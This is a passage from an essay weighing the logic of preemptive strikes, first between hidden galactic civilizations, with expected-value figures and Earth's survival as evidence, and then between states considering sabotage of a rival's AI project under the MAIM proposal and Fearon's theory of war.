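Dam works through the case where striking is easiest to justify, in which a neighbour is known to attack at every step. Over two later steps, the watcher expects 2.63 steps of life if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, an advantage of 0.72. Striking remains better as long as the watcher puts the chance of interference at 44.5% or less. That limit falls to 39.8% over six steps and 3.9% over two hundred. Liu's watcher does not know that its target will attack, so it gains less from striking and can tolerate a lower chance of interference.

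Doing nothing has the same weakness. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the watcher to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A much stronger attacker is then less sure of finding the watcher alive and attacks somebody else. The strike raises the watcher's expected life from 1.97 steps to 4.87. Dam concludes that his results "recommend no course", which is fair, but this example needs two hidden enemies in the right order. An unseen neighbour that dislikes unprovoked attacks seems more plausible. Changkun cites another argument that it is unwise to strike everything one finds if unseen civilizations can notice a strike more easily than they can find a civilization that hides.

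### Why is Earth still here?

If civilizations struck at the first sign of life, one of them should have struck Earth long ago. Its air has contained oxygen for about 2.4 billion years, and light crosses the galaxy in a hundred thousand years. Oxygen levels were low for most of that time, but observers with a good telescope could have looked for ozone, which forms from oxygen and is detectable at small concentrations. Smith makes the same point about civilizations, arguing that the galaxy's most advanced ones could inspect every star and wipe out whatever they found.

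Machines could have struck first without waiting for orders. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes the sudden rise of enemies as a strong motive either for hiding or for sending out "berserkers", probes that destroy possible rivals in advance. Korhonen thinks very old civilizations could have put such machines in most star systems, and that letting them wait until the target had technology would be a poor plan.

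A defender of the premise can reply that a planet with only microbes is not an urgent threat. Earth took more than two billion years to get from an oxygen-rich atmosphere to radio, so even a watcher on the far side of the galaxy could wait a hundred thousand years between looks. If watchers wait for radio before striking, we can learn little about them from Earth's survival, because a watcher with near-light-speed weapons that saw our broadcasts of the 1920s could have hit us by now only if it was within about 50 light-years, a region with roughly two thousand stars.

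But a distant watcher that takes Liu's premise literally cannot wait for radio. Light from Earth takes 10,000 years to reach a watcher 10,000 light-years away, and a strike takes at least as long to come back, so the watcher would have to launch on seeing hunter-gatherers. Earth's survival is therefore evidence against the existence of distant watchers that are able to strike and take the premise literally.

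Earth's survival is weaker evidence against strikes on living planets than it looks, because destroyed planets have no observers. The time we took to evolve is still informative. If strikes hit living planets about once every hundred million years, a planet where intelligence took one billion years to evolve would be about 22,000 times as likely to survive long enough as one where it took two billion. Most surviving observers would then have evolved quickly, if quick evolution is possible, and we did not. So such strikes are probably much rarer than that, or nobody is making them.

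### Sabotaging a rival's AI

On Earth, the question is whether a state should attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem: a state about to become much stronger than everyone else cannot reliably promise restraint.

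Under Powell's condition, if AI would raise one side's chance of winning a war from 50% to 95%, the other side should fight now only if war would destroy less than 31% of what is at stake. A full nuclear war would destroy far more, so this reasoning does not support one even against a very large AI lead. Sabotage destroys little by itself, but it could escalate. If it had a 10% chance of setting off a war that would destroy 80% of what is at stake, the expected loss would be 8%, and a shift of nine percentage points in the chance of winning would justify the sabotage. If the chance of escalation were 50%, the shift would have to be nearly 70 points. Both calculations favor sabotage by assuming that one attack ends the rival's project for good.

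Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal along these lines, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covertly interfering with training and then, if that failed, by launching cyberattacks on power supplies or physical attacks on data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try. The three think the great powers are already in something like this situation. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

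MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to attack a rival over its research, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack. That makes MAIM closer to the preventive war that American planners rejected in the 1950s. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison and doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a determined rival. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), was more sympathetic to deterrence but argued that it would need clearer and earlier red lines.

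Timing is the main difficulty. If a government noticed fully automated research as late as outsiders noticed the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, half of an eighteen-month takeoff could pass before it began to act. To avoid that delay, it might have to strike well before anything dangerous existed, perhaps once a project reached a certain amount of computing power, and it would sometimes attack projects that were never going to succeed. A distant watcher faces the same choice between striking too early and striking too late.

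The threat would also give companies and governments reason to hide their projects and spread the work over many sites, and secrecy shortens everyone's warning time. They might also cut safety testing to finish sooner. Defenders of MAIM can answer that states will spy on and sabotage each other in any case, so agreed limits would be better than none. That is a good argument for discussing limits, but it does not show that the threat would prevent conflict.

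Governments on Earth know a good deal about each other's aims, so they can distinguish what a rival could do from what it wants to do more easily than civilizations around different stars could. But a state that expects to lose influence may have reason to strike first even if it does not believe its rival wants to destroy it. It may fear the peace it would otherwise have to accept, as Fearon argued about 1914. Friendly assurances from the leading state would not remove that fear, because it concerns what the leader will be able to demand.

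Fearon's theory also suggests a way to avoid a first strike, though Liu's civilizations could hardly use it. A rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because that removes the motive to attack it. In nineteenth-century Europe, a power that won territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too. Similarly, a state leading in AI might share the benefits of a breakthrough or accept a ceiling on training that the other side's inspectors could check. OpenAI paused a training run in August 2026, which showed that a developer can stop, but a foreign government would need to see for itself that the machines were idle.
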